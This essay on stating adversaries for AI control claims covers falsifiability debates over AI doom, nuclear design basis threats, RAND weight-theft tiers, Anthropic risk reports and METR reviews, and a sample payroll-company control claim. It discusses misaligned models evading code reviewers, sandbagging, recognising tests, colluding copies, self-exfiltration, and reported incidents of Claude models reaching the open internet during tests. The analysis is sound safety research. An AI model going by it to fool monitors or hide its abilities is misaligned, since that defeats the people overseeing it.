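If honest mistakes are the only danger, the overseers should always inspect the code. They will miss one failure in ten, at an average cost of $1,000 per failure. But a hostile system that knows this policy will always use email, and every failure will cost $10,000. If the overseers instead toss a coin each day to decide which to inspect, and the system cannot see the result, they will catch half of its attempts whether it uses code or email, and the average cost will fall to $5,000. If the failures are honest mistakes,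 however, tossing a coin raises their average cost from $1,000 to $5,000.

Past frequencies are a good guide to honest mistakes, because these do not shift towards whatever goes unchecked, but a poor guide to an adversary that can see the defence before choosing its attack. In this example, tossing a coin is better on average only if more than four in nine failures come from a hostile system. If the share is lower, preparing for the adversary does more harm than good, unless an adversary could do much more damage than an ordinary mistake. It often could, since a hostile system could choose the most damaging email to send.

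A planner can therefore estimate the probability that a model is an adversary, and use worst-case reasoning to judge what it would do if it is. Suppose developers think there is a 5% chance that training has given them a misaligned model. If a misaligned model can examine 100 of the 1,000 actions in the earlier example, it has a 26% chance of finding one that the reviewers miss, so the overall risk from misalignment is 1.3%. With unlimited search, the risk would be 5%. Disputing the 5% estimate requires evidence about what training produces, and disputing the 26% requires evidence about how well the model can search and how much it knows about its reviewers.

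## When claims about an adversary cannot be tested

Evidence can correct an estimate of how well a model searches for weaknesses, but it cannot correct some other claims about adversaries. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. For example, a claim about a cipher's strength would be shown false if someone found a faster attack than the claim allows. It is much harder to say what observation would refute the claim that a smarter AI will get round any safeguard.

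Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, finds the same defect in a great deal of everyday security advice.

### A password nobody has guessed

People can see that a system is insecure when somebody breaks into it. If nobody has, they still cannot conclude that it is secure, because an attacker capable of breaking in may not have tried yet.

Suppose someone claims that a thief will guess a certain six-character bank password. A correct guess would confirm the claim, but without a time limit, no amount of trouble-free use can refute it, because a thief may still guess the password later. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters, one of only about 309 million possible, at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

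Herley extends this to all advice of the form "unless you do X, you are not secure". Let Y be the set of passwords that will keep an account safe, and let X be the set that satisfy some rule, such as having more than eight characters. Anyone who says that the rule is necessary is saying that every password in Y is also in X:

Y ⊆ X.

Nobody can refute this claim by observation. A counterexample would be a password in Y but not in X, that is, a short password that will keep the account safe, and nobody can observe that a password belongs to Y because membership depends on the whole future. The same proof works for any rule. If a bank announced that passwords are insecure unless they contain the name of a fish, no customer's experience could prove the bank wrong.

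The claim that the rule is *sufficient* is the reverse, X ⊆ Y, and one break-in to an account whose password follows the rule refutes it. Years without a break-in are consistent with both claims. People therefore easily go from saying "this is enough" to saying "this is required", and later evidence never exposes the mistake.

As a result, precautions accumulate, because a new attack is a reason to add one but no observation is a reason to drop one. Herley cites a calculation about the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise the passwords and which account each belongs to. That comes to 4,525 bits, which is as hard as memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

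Herley concludes that nobody is finding out whether the advice works, not that it is worthless. The suggested remedy is to state when a precaution should make a visible difference. Lifeboats, for example, make a difference to passengers only if the ship sinks, so a test of their value has to compare sinkings with and without lifeboats rather than ordinary crossings.

Herley's fifteen safe years count against any claim that includes a rate, but how strongly depends on the rate. If thieves had an even chance of guessing such a password each year, it would last fifteen years only once in 32,768 cases. If they had a 1% chance each year, it would last that long 86% of the time. The fifteen years therefore nearly rule out the higher rate but barely count against the lower one. They can't refute a claim that names no rate, because whoever makes it can always say the rate is lower.

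### What an attacker can and cannot do

Security proofs have the same problem, because they start from assumptions about the attacker. A single successful attack can refute an assumption that the attacker cannot do something, such as solve a certain problem in a feasible time, as happened with HAWK. But no observation can refute an assumption that the attacker can do something, such as get the file in which a website stores its hashed passwords. Even if nobody steals the file for thirty years, a pessimist can still say that somebody could have.

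Designers who underestimate their adversary therefore discover their mistake through experience, sometimes brutally, but those who overestimate it do not. It is safe to assume, as Shannon did, that the enemy knows the system, but a designer who does so will not learn from experience if the assumption was unnecessary. Herley considers the wasted effort tolerable when people do the work once, such as analysing a key exchange method, and much more serious when they do it every day. By that standard, a developer should be more willing to verify a piece of software against an imaginary super-attacker than to have people review every action of an AI system to guard against one.

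Mathematical proof can sometimes settle claims about an adversary that observation cannot. Shannon proved, for example, that no attacker, however clever, can read a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the enciphered text alone, but few safeguards for AI have a comparable proof.

Herley singles out the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" as too flexible to test, because the absence of a break-in can be explained by saying the attackers were not motivated enough. The claim "A sufficiently intelligent AI could defeat any safeguard" has the same problem, since any AI that fails can be dismissed as not intelligent enough. The word "could" makes the claim even harder to test, because an AI that never tries might have succeeded if it had.

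"Sufficiently" can be precise if it refers to a stated threshold. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are faster than the old ones on sufficiently large puzzles, and Majdoddin calculated how large. A person who talks about sufficiently intelligent AI could likewise name a threshold, such as a score on a particular test. Optimists who claim that a sufficiently careful developer can control any AI should also say how careful is sufficient. Otherwise, they can call every developer who loses control careless, and no evidence could refute their claim.

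### Falsification by public challenge

Naor proposes that a cryptographic assumption should come with a public challenge, a puzzle that somebody could solve if the assumption were false. The RSA challenge numbers are an example. Naor sorts assumptions into three classes according to how much work it takes to set the puzzle and check the answer.

The assumption that factoring is hard belongs to the best class, which Naor calls *efficiently falsifiable*. A method that factors only one product in 100,000 can be enough to refute the assumption, but it would almost certainly fail on a single random product. Naor therefore lets the solver choose from a huge number of products. The challenge consists of a simple hash function and a target value, and the solver has to find two primes of the right length whose product hashes to the target. So many products hash to the target that the method can very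 likely factor some of them. The challenge is still short, and the judge only has to multiply, hash and check that the factors are prime.

The assumption behind RSA encryption is only *falsifiable*. The solver receives N, an exponent e and a number s, and must find a number a such that aᵉ leaves the remainder s when divided by N. With N = 3233, e = 17 and s = 2790, the answer is 65. The judge can easily check this answer but can't tell from it whether N is a product of two large primes, so a solver who could choose N might pick one that is easy for some other reason. The judge therefore has to make the products and publish about 1/ε of them, which is a million if ε is one in a million.

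The Difference RSA assumption is only *somewhat falsifiable*. The attacker sees pairs of numbers whose e-th powers differ by a fixed amount (again counting only remainders) and has to find a new pair. The attacker chooses one number in each example, so nobody can prepare the examples in advance. The judge has to run the attacker's program about 1/ε times and answer its requests each time. For the same reason, Naor puts in this class the plain claim that a signature scheme or a cipher such as AES is secure. A claim that an AI safeguard works could hardly be easier to test, because the judge would have to run the AI and let it respond to what it finds.

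One of Naor's examples fits none of the three. The "knowledge of exponent" assumption is that for every program that can produce a certain kind of pair, there is another program that produces the same pairs together with the secret exponent connecting them. Refuting it would require a program with no such partner, and a long failed search for a partner would not prove that none exists. The claim that for every safeguard there is a strategy that defeats it has the same structure. A critic would have to produce a safeguard that no strategy defeats, and the fact that nobody has defeated a safeguard so far does not prove that no strategy can.

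Naor's method therefore helps with claims about what attackers cannot do. An unsolved puzzle still does not prove such a claim, and Naor admits that his classes ignore how long and how hard people have tried. He also asks for falsifiable assumptions about the abilities of human users, who are often described as the weakest link in security. Such assumptions would be useful to cryptographers and to anyone whose plan for controlling AI depends on its overseers resisting persuasion.

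### The charge against predictions of doom

The best-known complaint of this kind about AI is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay in which the founders of the AI company Mechanize respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The founders have a stake in the matter, since they begin by saying that critics expect their work to destroy the world. The essay criticizes the thesis that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

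Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about systems weaker than a superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. But if the theory's only testable predictions are about superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these developments all along.

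Barnett and colleagues object in particular to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. They reply that one could dismiss anybody's behaviour as evidence in this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

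The cookie example is persuasive because people know so much about colleagues. They have often eaten cookies that colleagues brought to the office, and poisoners are extremely rare. Nobody has a record like that for superintelligent AI. Developers also train AI to act friendly by rewarding thousands of friendly gestures and discouraging other behaviour, which nobody did with the colleague.

A question on LessWrong, *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, complains that earlier work by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom cannot be falsified because it lists many possible routes to extinction, so a critic who rules out one soon meets another. This is frustrating for the critic, but a danger can have several causes. The proper test is to ask for a complete list of routes and then examine them one at a time.

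The Mechanize essay also treats the theory as having already failed a test. Barnett and colleagues say the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. But a theory that makes no predictions cannot have made a false one. Their best defence is that the theory's supporters first accepted this prediction and later withdrew it. That is a complaint about the supporters, and it would need dated quotations as evidence.

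Both sides also use labels that fit almost anything. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including blackmail and scheming by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a period of extreme antisemitism from the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are all distinctly human. But humans have done nearly everything, so a theory of "human drives" could also fit most misconduct. Choosing between the theories requires an observation that only one of them can explain. S.K., who answered the essay line by line on LessWrong, offers GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which is at least the right sort of evidence, though people have strange fixations too.

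A commenter on a repost of the essay thinks the argument about alien minds is a distraction. The commenter writes that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. If so, the fact that an AI's faults are human ones should not reassure us.

### Untestable claims can be true

Yudkowsky had answered the general complaint in his 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. A spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, boasts that everyone who withdrew after two years got back 144% of what they put in. A critic expects the scheme to collapse but cannot promise that it will happen within the next two years. The spokesman calls the critic's prediction unfalsifiable and describes his own, that everybody will get their money, as bold and clear.

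The spokesman's prediction is easier to falsify, but it would be foolish to act on it. Yudkowsky gives the simpler example of a coin. One toss has an even chance of refuting the theory that the coin always lands heads and no chance of refuting the theory that it is fair, but that is no reason to believe the coin always lands heads.

Yudkowsky is right that being easy to refute is only one virtue of a belief, and that true beliefs may lack it. But in both examples somebody could run a better test. A fair coin would land heads twenty times in a row only about once in a million tries. An auditor could open the scheme's accounts and see whether the payments came from investments or from new deposits. The critic's theory therefore makes a risky prediction that can be checked well before the collapse. Barnett and colleagues are asking for the equivalent of an audit. A good answer would tell them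 what to look for inside an AI system and what they should not find there if the theory is wrong.

One reviewer of the dialogue doubted that anybody argued like the spokesman. Barnett and colleagues don't quite do so, because they rely on the good record of existing models but also have a theory of why it should continue. Evolution could influence human brains only through genes, which hold very little of what a brain learns, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They infer that developers will mostly get what they train for. That theory needs testing on more capable models as much as the rival theory does.

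S.K. gives two reasons why good behaviour so far is weak evidence. No current model could survive on its own or take over the world, so even a model with either goal would gain nothing by trying. The best models can also probably detect when somebody is testing them. A commenter on the repost adds that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it in weaker ones, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. These are reasonable explanations for why evidence is missing, but they are not a substitute for it.

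Some evidence has come from the escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026, after the essay came out. The escapes look more like reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward without doing what its developers wanted, than like a plan to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as a plausible risk, but Yudkowsky had long argued that a dangerous model need not be hostile. Each side can fit the escapes into its account because neither had said beforehand how it would interpret them.

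### A test that nobody might survive

Another, more specific defence from Yudkowsky and Soares is that the decisive experiment might kill the experimenters. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on their book's website, they point out that developers can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, but then have to apply the results to systems that could. They compare this to making a colleague, Bob, mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would make a good dictator of the whole country. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so his conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who has to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he abdicates.

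Developers could try to fool a model into thinking it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the experiment would cover only models stupid enough to be fooled. Developers could also study a model's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But they would need a theory of how minds change as they become more intelligent, and nobody would have tested that theory on a superintelligence.

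To show how a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens visiting Earth before Newton's time. The aliens will make humanity rich if it completes one interstellar delivery, and destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newton's mechanics, which passes every test they can think of apart from a few small anomalies, such as a slight drift in the orbit of Mercury. Relying on it would still ruin the delivery, because it breaks down near the speed of light.

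The scientists' chances would depend on whether they could send slower ships first. Newton's formula underestimates a ship's momentum by only 0.5% at 10% of the speed of light, but at 90% it gives less than half the true value. If they launched a series of faster and faster probes, they would measure the error while it was still small. They couldn't do this if they had to make the delivery on their first flight.

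Barnett and colleagues think that AI development resembles the series of probes. They see a long continuum between a powerless agent and one that could take over the world, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle because it would be hard to shut down but could not easily conquer anyone. In their view, developers would have time to notice and correct problems along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and other AI.

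Even if AI improves gradually, there will be a first system that could take over if it tried, and nobody can rehearse that exact situation. But the last system that developers tested would then be only slightly weaker, so they would have less to guess. The comparison with spacecraft is also too favourable to the optimists in one respect, because an AI that recognises a test may behave better until the test is over, whereas tracking a probe does not change how it flies.

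### What a passed test is worth

People who say that AI is safe face the same difficulty. By Herley's argument, no observation can establish that a model will never cause a disaster. Barnett and colleagues can show that developers fixed the problems they noticed in earlier models, but not that developers noticed every problem. No AI has tried to kill everyone, but this doesn't prove that none will, just as fifteen years without a break-in doesn't prove that a six-letter password is secure.

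Harms, a researcher at MIRI who was answering a different critic of the book, takes the point further. He believes that tests do reveal misbehaviour in current models. But even if everything seemed fine, he writes, he would not believe that language models are aligned, because human values are complex and fragile. This sounds like exactly the attitude that the Mechanize essay condemns, and some simple arithmetic shows how far it is defensible. Suppose that a developer starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would always pass a certain test:

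| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance that a model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 49% |

If aligned models always pass a test and misaligned models pass 95% of the time, a failure proves that the model is misaligned, while a pass lowers the estimated probability of misalignment only from 50% to 49%. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat blackmail as strong evidence of misalignment and politeness as weak evidence against it. But they have to give politeness some weight, because if a failure would raise their estimate, a pass has to lower it. Over many different tests, the small reductions should add up, unless a model that can fool one test can fool them all.

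Their real disagreement with Barnett and colleagues is therefore about how often a misaligned model would pass. This is partly an empirical question, because developers can train a model to have a hidden aim and count how often their tests catch it. However, a model that acquired its aim by accident might hide it better or worse.

Harms also says that if the evidence for an idea is inconclusive, the fault is in the evidence, not the idea. That is true, but people still have to decide what to do. Herley notes that people have used unfalsifiable claims to justify both password rules and government spying, and nobody can act on all such claims. S.K. has a better argument for caution, which does not need certainty and uses a probability that critics can examine. S.K. argues that if superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, it would still be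 wrong to build it.

### A claim that could fail

The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI will get round any safeguard contains a question about skill that people could test safely. Here is one way to rewrite it:

> By 31 December 2027, the best AI model on public sale will be able, in at least half of its attempts, to copy a secret file from a sealed computer without setting off an alarm. For each attempt it will have 30 days, ten copies of itself, $100,000 worth of computing and the full design of the defences, but not the keys.

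The testers would build ten such computers, each with a different set of defences, and give the model one attempt at each. If it succeeded once or not at all, that would count against the claim, because a model with at least an even chance each time would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The people who built the defences should also make a prediction, such as that the model will succeed in no more than 5% of attempts. Three successes out of ten would count against that prediction about as strongly. Two successes would not be enough to reject either claim, so the testers would have to build more computers.

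A believer might explain a poor result by saying that the model wasn't trying. That can happen, as Claude's first attempts on AES showed. The testers could guard against it by including a few computers with a weakness the model has exploited before, and discarding the results if it fails to exploit that weakness again. This would detect low effort, but not a model deliberately saving its best methods for later.

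The believer could also say that the 2027 model was not intelligent enough. That reply would be fair the first time, if the believer also named a more capable model, a new date and a result that would change their mind.

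## How a control proposal should state its adversary

Anyone who predicts that a model will break out of a sealed computer has to say how many copies, how much money and how many days the model will get. A company that says its AI system is under control is making the opposite prediction, and outsiders can check that prediction only if the company describes the adversary in similar detail. Operators of nuclear plants in the United States have worked from a similar description of their own adversaries since 1979.

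### Attackers in a regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its description of the adversary a *design basis threat*, which it says sets out the general attributes of people who might try to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material. According to the 2007 Federal Register notice of the current rule, covered operators must defend against these people "with high assurance".

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* section on physical protection, as in force in July 2026, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to target. They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many. They have automatic weapons with silencers, hand-carried explosives, and vehicles. Someone inside the plant may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the attack. Operators also have to prepare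 for truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks. The description varies with the site, so companies that store spent fuel under a general licence need not plan for boat bombs.

A separate section of the regulations says that operators need not design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. When the NRC revised the rule in 2007, it also decided not to add attacks with large aircraft, because it considered defending against them the job of other government agencies. It keeps the number of attackers and other details secret, so the public can see what kind of adversary a plant should withstand but not how large a force.

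In arguments about AI, people often confuse how dangerous an attacker could be with which attackers a particular defender has to stop. This rule separates the two questions. An army could capture a power station, but the rule makes the government responsible for stopping armies and the operator responsible for stopping all other attackers.

### People who want to steal a model

AI companies have a similar kind of description for thieves. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND sorted the people who might try into five categories, each with a rough upper limit on its resources:

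| Category | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | several days | $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professional | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | several months | $1 million |
| Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

A company can then say which categories its security should defeat. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it began applying a stricter security standard, ASL-3, to its most capable model. The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover states that single out Anthropic with new kinds of attack, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. About a week before the standard took effect,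 Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly employees who have lasting access to the systems that handle the model's weights or can request it. Outside critics objected that this change weakened the standard, which they could do because Anthropic had published the exclusion.

An AI model is difficult to place in RAND's table. Twenty copies working for a week might be better than a crime syndicate at finding software flaws but worse than an amateur at getting past a receptionist. A model that a company uses for its own research also has the kind of lasting access that led Anthropic to exclude some of its employees. Companies therefore need a separate description for when the model itself is the adversary.

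### A limit on capability expires

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the adversary it considers. It covers models that existed on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that Anthropic used only internally. It considers eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, among them sabotaging safety research and copying itself to outside computers. It argues that the risk is low, starting from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being detected.

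Much of the rest of the argument depends on the claim that the models are bad at hiding their aims. Anthropic has not seen its models pursue a severe hidden aim and counts that as evidence that they have none. This inference is reasonable only if the claim is true.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or to training that made the models well-behaved. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think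 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

If a company is safe mainly because its model is not capable enough to do serious harm, it has to establish this again for each more capable model. Safeguards that no model could defeat would still work against a more capable one, but a claim that current models can't defeat them has to be checked again. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its argument.

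Even the date of expiry is hard to establish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold meant to give an early warning.

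A test can reveal a limit on a model's abilities only if the model fails it. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound without writing harder tasks. It still judged, partly from trends in earlier models and from what Anthropic had told it, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The full title of METR's November publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

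Models that suspect a test make this worse, because they might hide a dangerous skill by underperforming, as well as a bad aim by behaving well. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company cannot have such a record before it releases a model.

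Researchers can discard the tests in which a model writes that it may be in a test. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose their main case studies this way in one audit, but warned that the method is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

### Agents without a fixed boundary

Security engineers also complain that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account, are hard to secure in the usual way. Engineers usually pick a small part of a system, called the trusted computing base, that enforces the rules and that attackers cannot influence. In many computers, for example, the processor always refuses to run anything stored in areas of memory reserved for data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an agent the trusted part includes the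 language model, which may respond differently to the same request and whose workings nobody fully understands.

Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model that correctly blocks forbidden actions 99% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying could exploit the remaining 1%. They think that building provable defences on such a component may be impossible.

It is also hard to specify what an agent should be allowed to do. The maker of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but the access an agent needs changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on one page of GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and track tasks. The agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the page, the agent no longer needs to write anything.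 A person or a program therefore has to work out the right limit for each request from the user's ordinary wording.

Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the 2003 guidelines on threat models for internet protocols, reaches a similar conclusion in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). He describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and trying to limit the damage.

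In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) try to give AI systems the kind of security game that cryptographers use for signatures. They define one game without an attacker, to establish whether the system does its job, and another with an attacker. Separate switches specify whether the attacker can see inside the model, tamper with the training data, or add text to what the model reads in use. Two defences that look very different can then face the same attacker.

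The referee has a harder job in this game than in the one for signatures, where a short calculation shows whether a forgery is valid. Villa and colleagues assume a rule, φ, that marks each result as acceptable or not:

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂,

where φ₁ stands for "helpful", φ₂ for "harmless" and ∧ for "and". They prove that designers can treat the two parts separately under their definitions. But they also say that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. If someone asks when their next meeting is, "after your current one" is correct and useless.

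Their attacker is also always somebody other than the model. They treat harm caused by the model's own failings as a safety problem, to which the security game does not apply. A game about control would have to make the model the attacker, and could limit its capability the way the signature game limits the attacker's running time. But capability has no unit as clear as a computing step, and a model's score on one set of tasks may be weak evidence of its skill at another.

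### Eight things to state

Proposals can still be far more specific than they usually are. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or disprove, and worries that people are discussing how to audit such claims before anyone has written them.

The table below lists eight things that a claim about control should state. The last column gives an example of each for an invented payroll company that uses an AI assistant to write changes to its software. People and a separate AI system review each change before release.

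| Item | What to state | The payroll company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The harm the adversary wants to cause | To get a change into the released software that exposes customers' pay records |
| Capability limit | The most it can do, and the evidence | It scores below 60 on a named test of concealing flaws in code. It scored 41 in March, after training intended to bring out its full ability |
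| Access | What it can read, change and contact | One copy of the code, on a machine with no internet connection, passwords or customer data |
| Knowledge of safeguards | What it knows about the defences | The whole review procedure, but not which changes will get a second review |
| Copies and coordination | How many there are, and who might help | Up to 20 copies with a shared aim, which can leave one another notes. No human helpers, and no help from the AI reviewer |
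| Attempts | How many tries it gets | Any number, until the company recognises one as deliberate and withdraws every copy |
| Tolerated failure rate | How often an attempt may succeed | At most one in 100 |
| What voids the claim | Changes after which nobody should rely on it | A new version or more training, a score of 60, a 21st copy, any new connection, or the end of September |

The stated goal of exposing pay records does not cover an assistant that wants to waste the company's money by working slowly, so the company would need another claim for that. The table also does not cover honest mistakes, which the company tracks in its ordinary bug records.

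The company can enforce several of the answers, such as how many copies to run and what the machine can connect to. It cannot decide how capable the assistant is, so that row needs the most evidence and the most room for error. The gap between 41 and 60 should be larger than any jump the company expects from one measurement to the next. Even then, the score is a weaker kind of limit than a cryptographer's, because a model with a modest score might still find something the test did not include.

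The assumption of "no help from the AI reviewer" may be false. If the reviewer is another copy of the assistant, the company has to count it as a 21st conspirator or explain why not.

Critics can object to particular rows. For example, someone who thinks the assistant could bribe an employee can object to "no human helpers". The company can then defend the assumption, or drop it and check whether the rest of the claim still holds.

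### Three hundred attempts without a failure

To support its figure of one in 100, the company could train a copy of the assistant to attempt the harm, give it the access and knowledge listed in the table, and count how often it succeeds. Suppose it fails in all 300 attempts.

If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

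p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. If the rate were any higher than that, a run as clean as this would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians therefore say that the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other large numbers of trials, dividing three by the number gives nearly the same answer, so a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean attempts.

The attempts have to be independent. If the 300 harmful changes were slight variations on ten ideas, and reviewers who could catch one version of an idea caught them all, the company would effectively have run about ten trials. Ten clean trials show only that the rate is below about 26%.

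The result also applies only to adversaries like the one the company tested. All 300 attempts came from one model with one kind of training, and the company would learn nothing about a cleverer model by running this one another 3,000 times. The queen-odds games against Stockfish were a poor guide to Leela for the same reason. The payroll company should therefore let its test model practise against the reviewers it will face, and repeat the trials when either side changes. Even then, a model that developed a harmful aim by accident might pursue it differently from the test model.

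A rate of 1% per attempt may or may not be acceptable, depending on what happens after a failed attempt. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the company recognises a failed attempt as deliberate. If the assistant keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught, its chance of succeeding is

s / (s + (1 − s)d).

When s is 1%, the assistant's chance of eventually succeeding is 1% if the company recognises every failed attempt and about 2% if it recognises half. But a reviewer who finds a flaw in a program will usually take it for a mistake, fix it and move on. If the company recognises one failed attempt in 100, the chance rises to about 50%. The 300 trials would give the same results in all three cases unless the testers also recorded what the reviewers thought they had found.

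### Whether a stated limit breeds false confidence

A table like this could do harm if managers remember that the assistant passed 300 trials but forget the column of conditions, or if staff work to satisfy the list instead of looking for what it omits. A written list also tends to describe attacks that have already happened. The NRC did not add truck bombs to its design basis threat until 1994, the year after terrorists set off a van bomb under the World Trade Center and an intruder drove a car through the gates of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

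A stated limit can also be false from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet.

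The same episode is also the best argument for stating limits. "No internet access" is definite enough that investigators could search for violations. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of tests that had also been online. After finding a fourth incident there, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. Nobody could run such a search for violations of "the model is safely contained". (A sceptic could fairly ask why Claude should be trusted to review Claude, which is the question about copies again.)

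A proposal can depend on a limit without stating it. If the testers had not written down that there was no internet connection, they would still have relied on it, and the mistake would have been harder to find. The objection is stronger against the limit on capability, which a company cannot enforce or easily check. A proposal that depends mostly on that limit deserves less confidence than one that would still work if the limit were wrong, even if both have passed the same trials.

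Nuclear regulators have a partial remedy. The NRC left aircraft attacks out of the design basis threat, so operators did not have to stop them, but in 2009 it required plants to plan how they would keep the fuel cool after an explosion or fire had destroyed a large part of the site. The payroll company could likewise prepare for damage by making sure it can withdraw a release within an hour and knows which customers to warn, in case the assistant is better at hiding flaws than its March score indicated.
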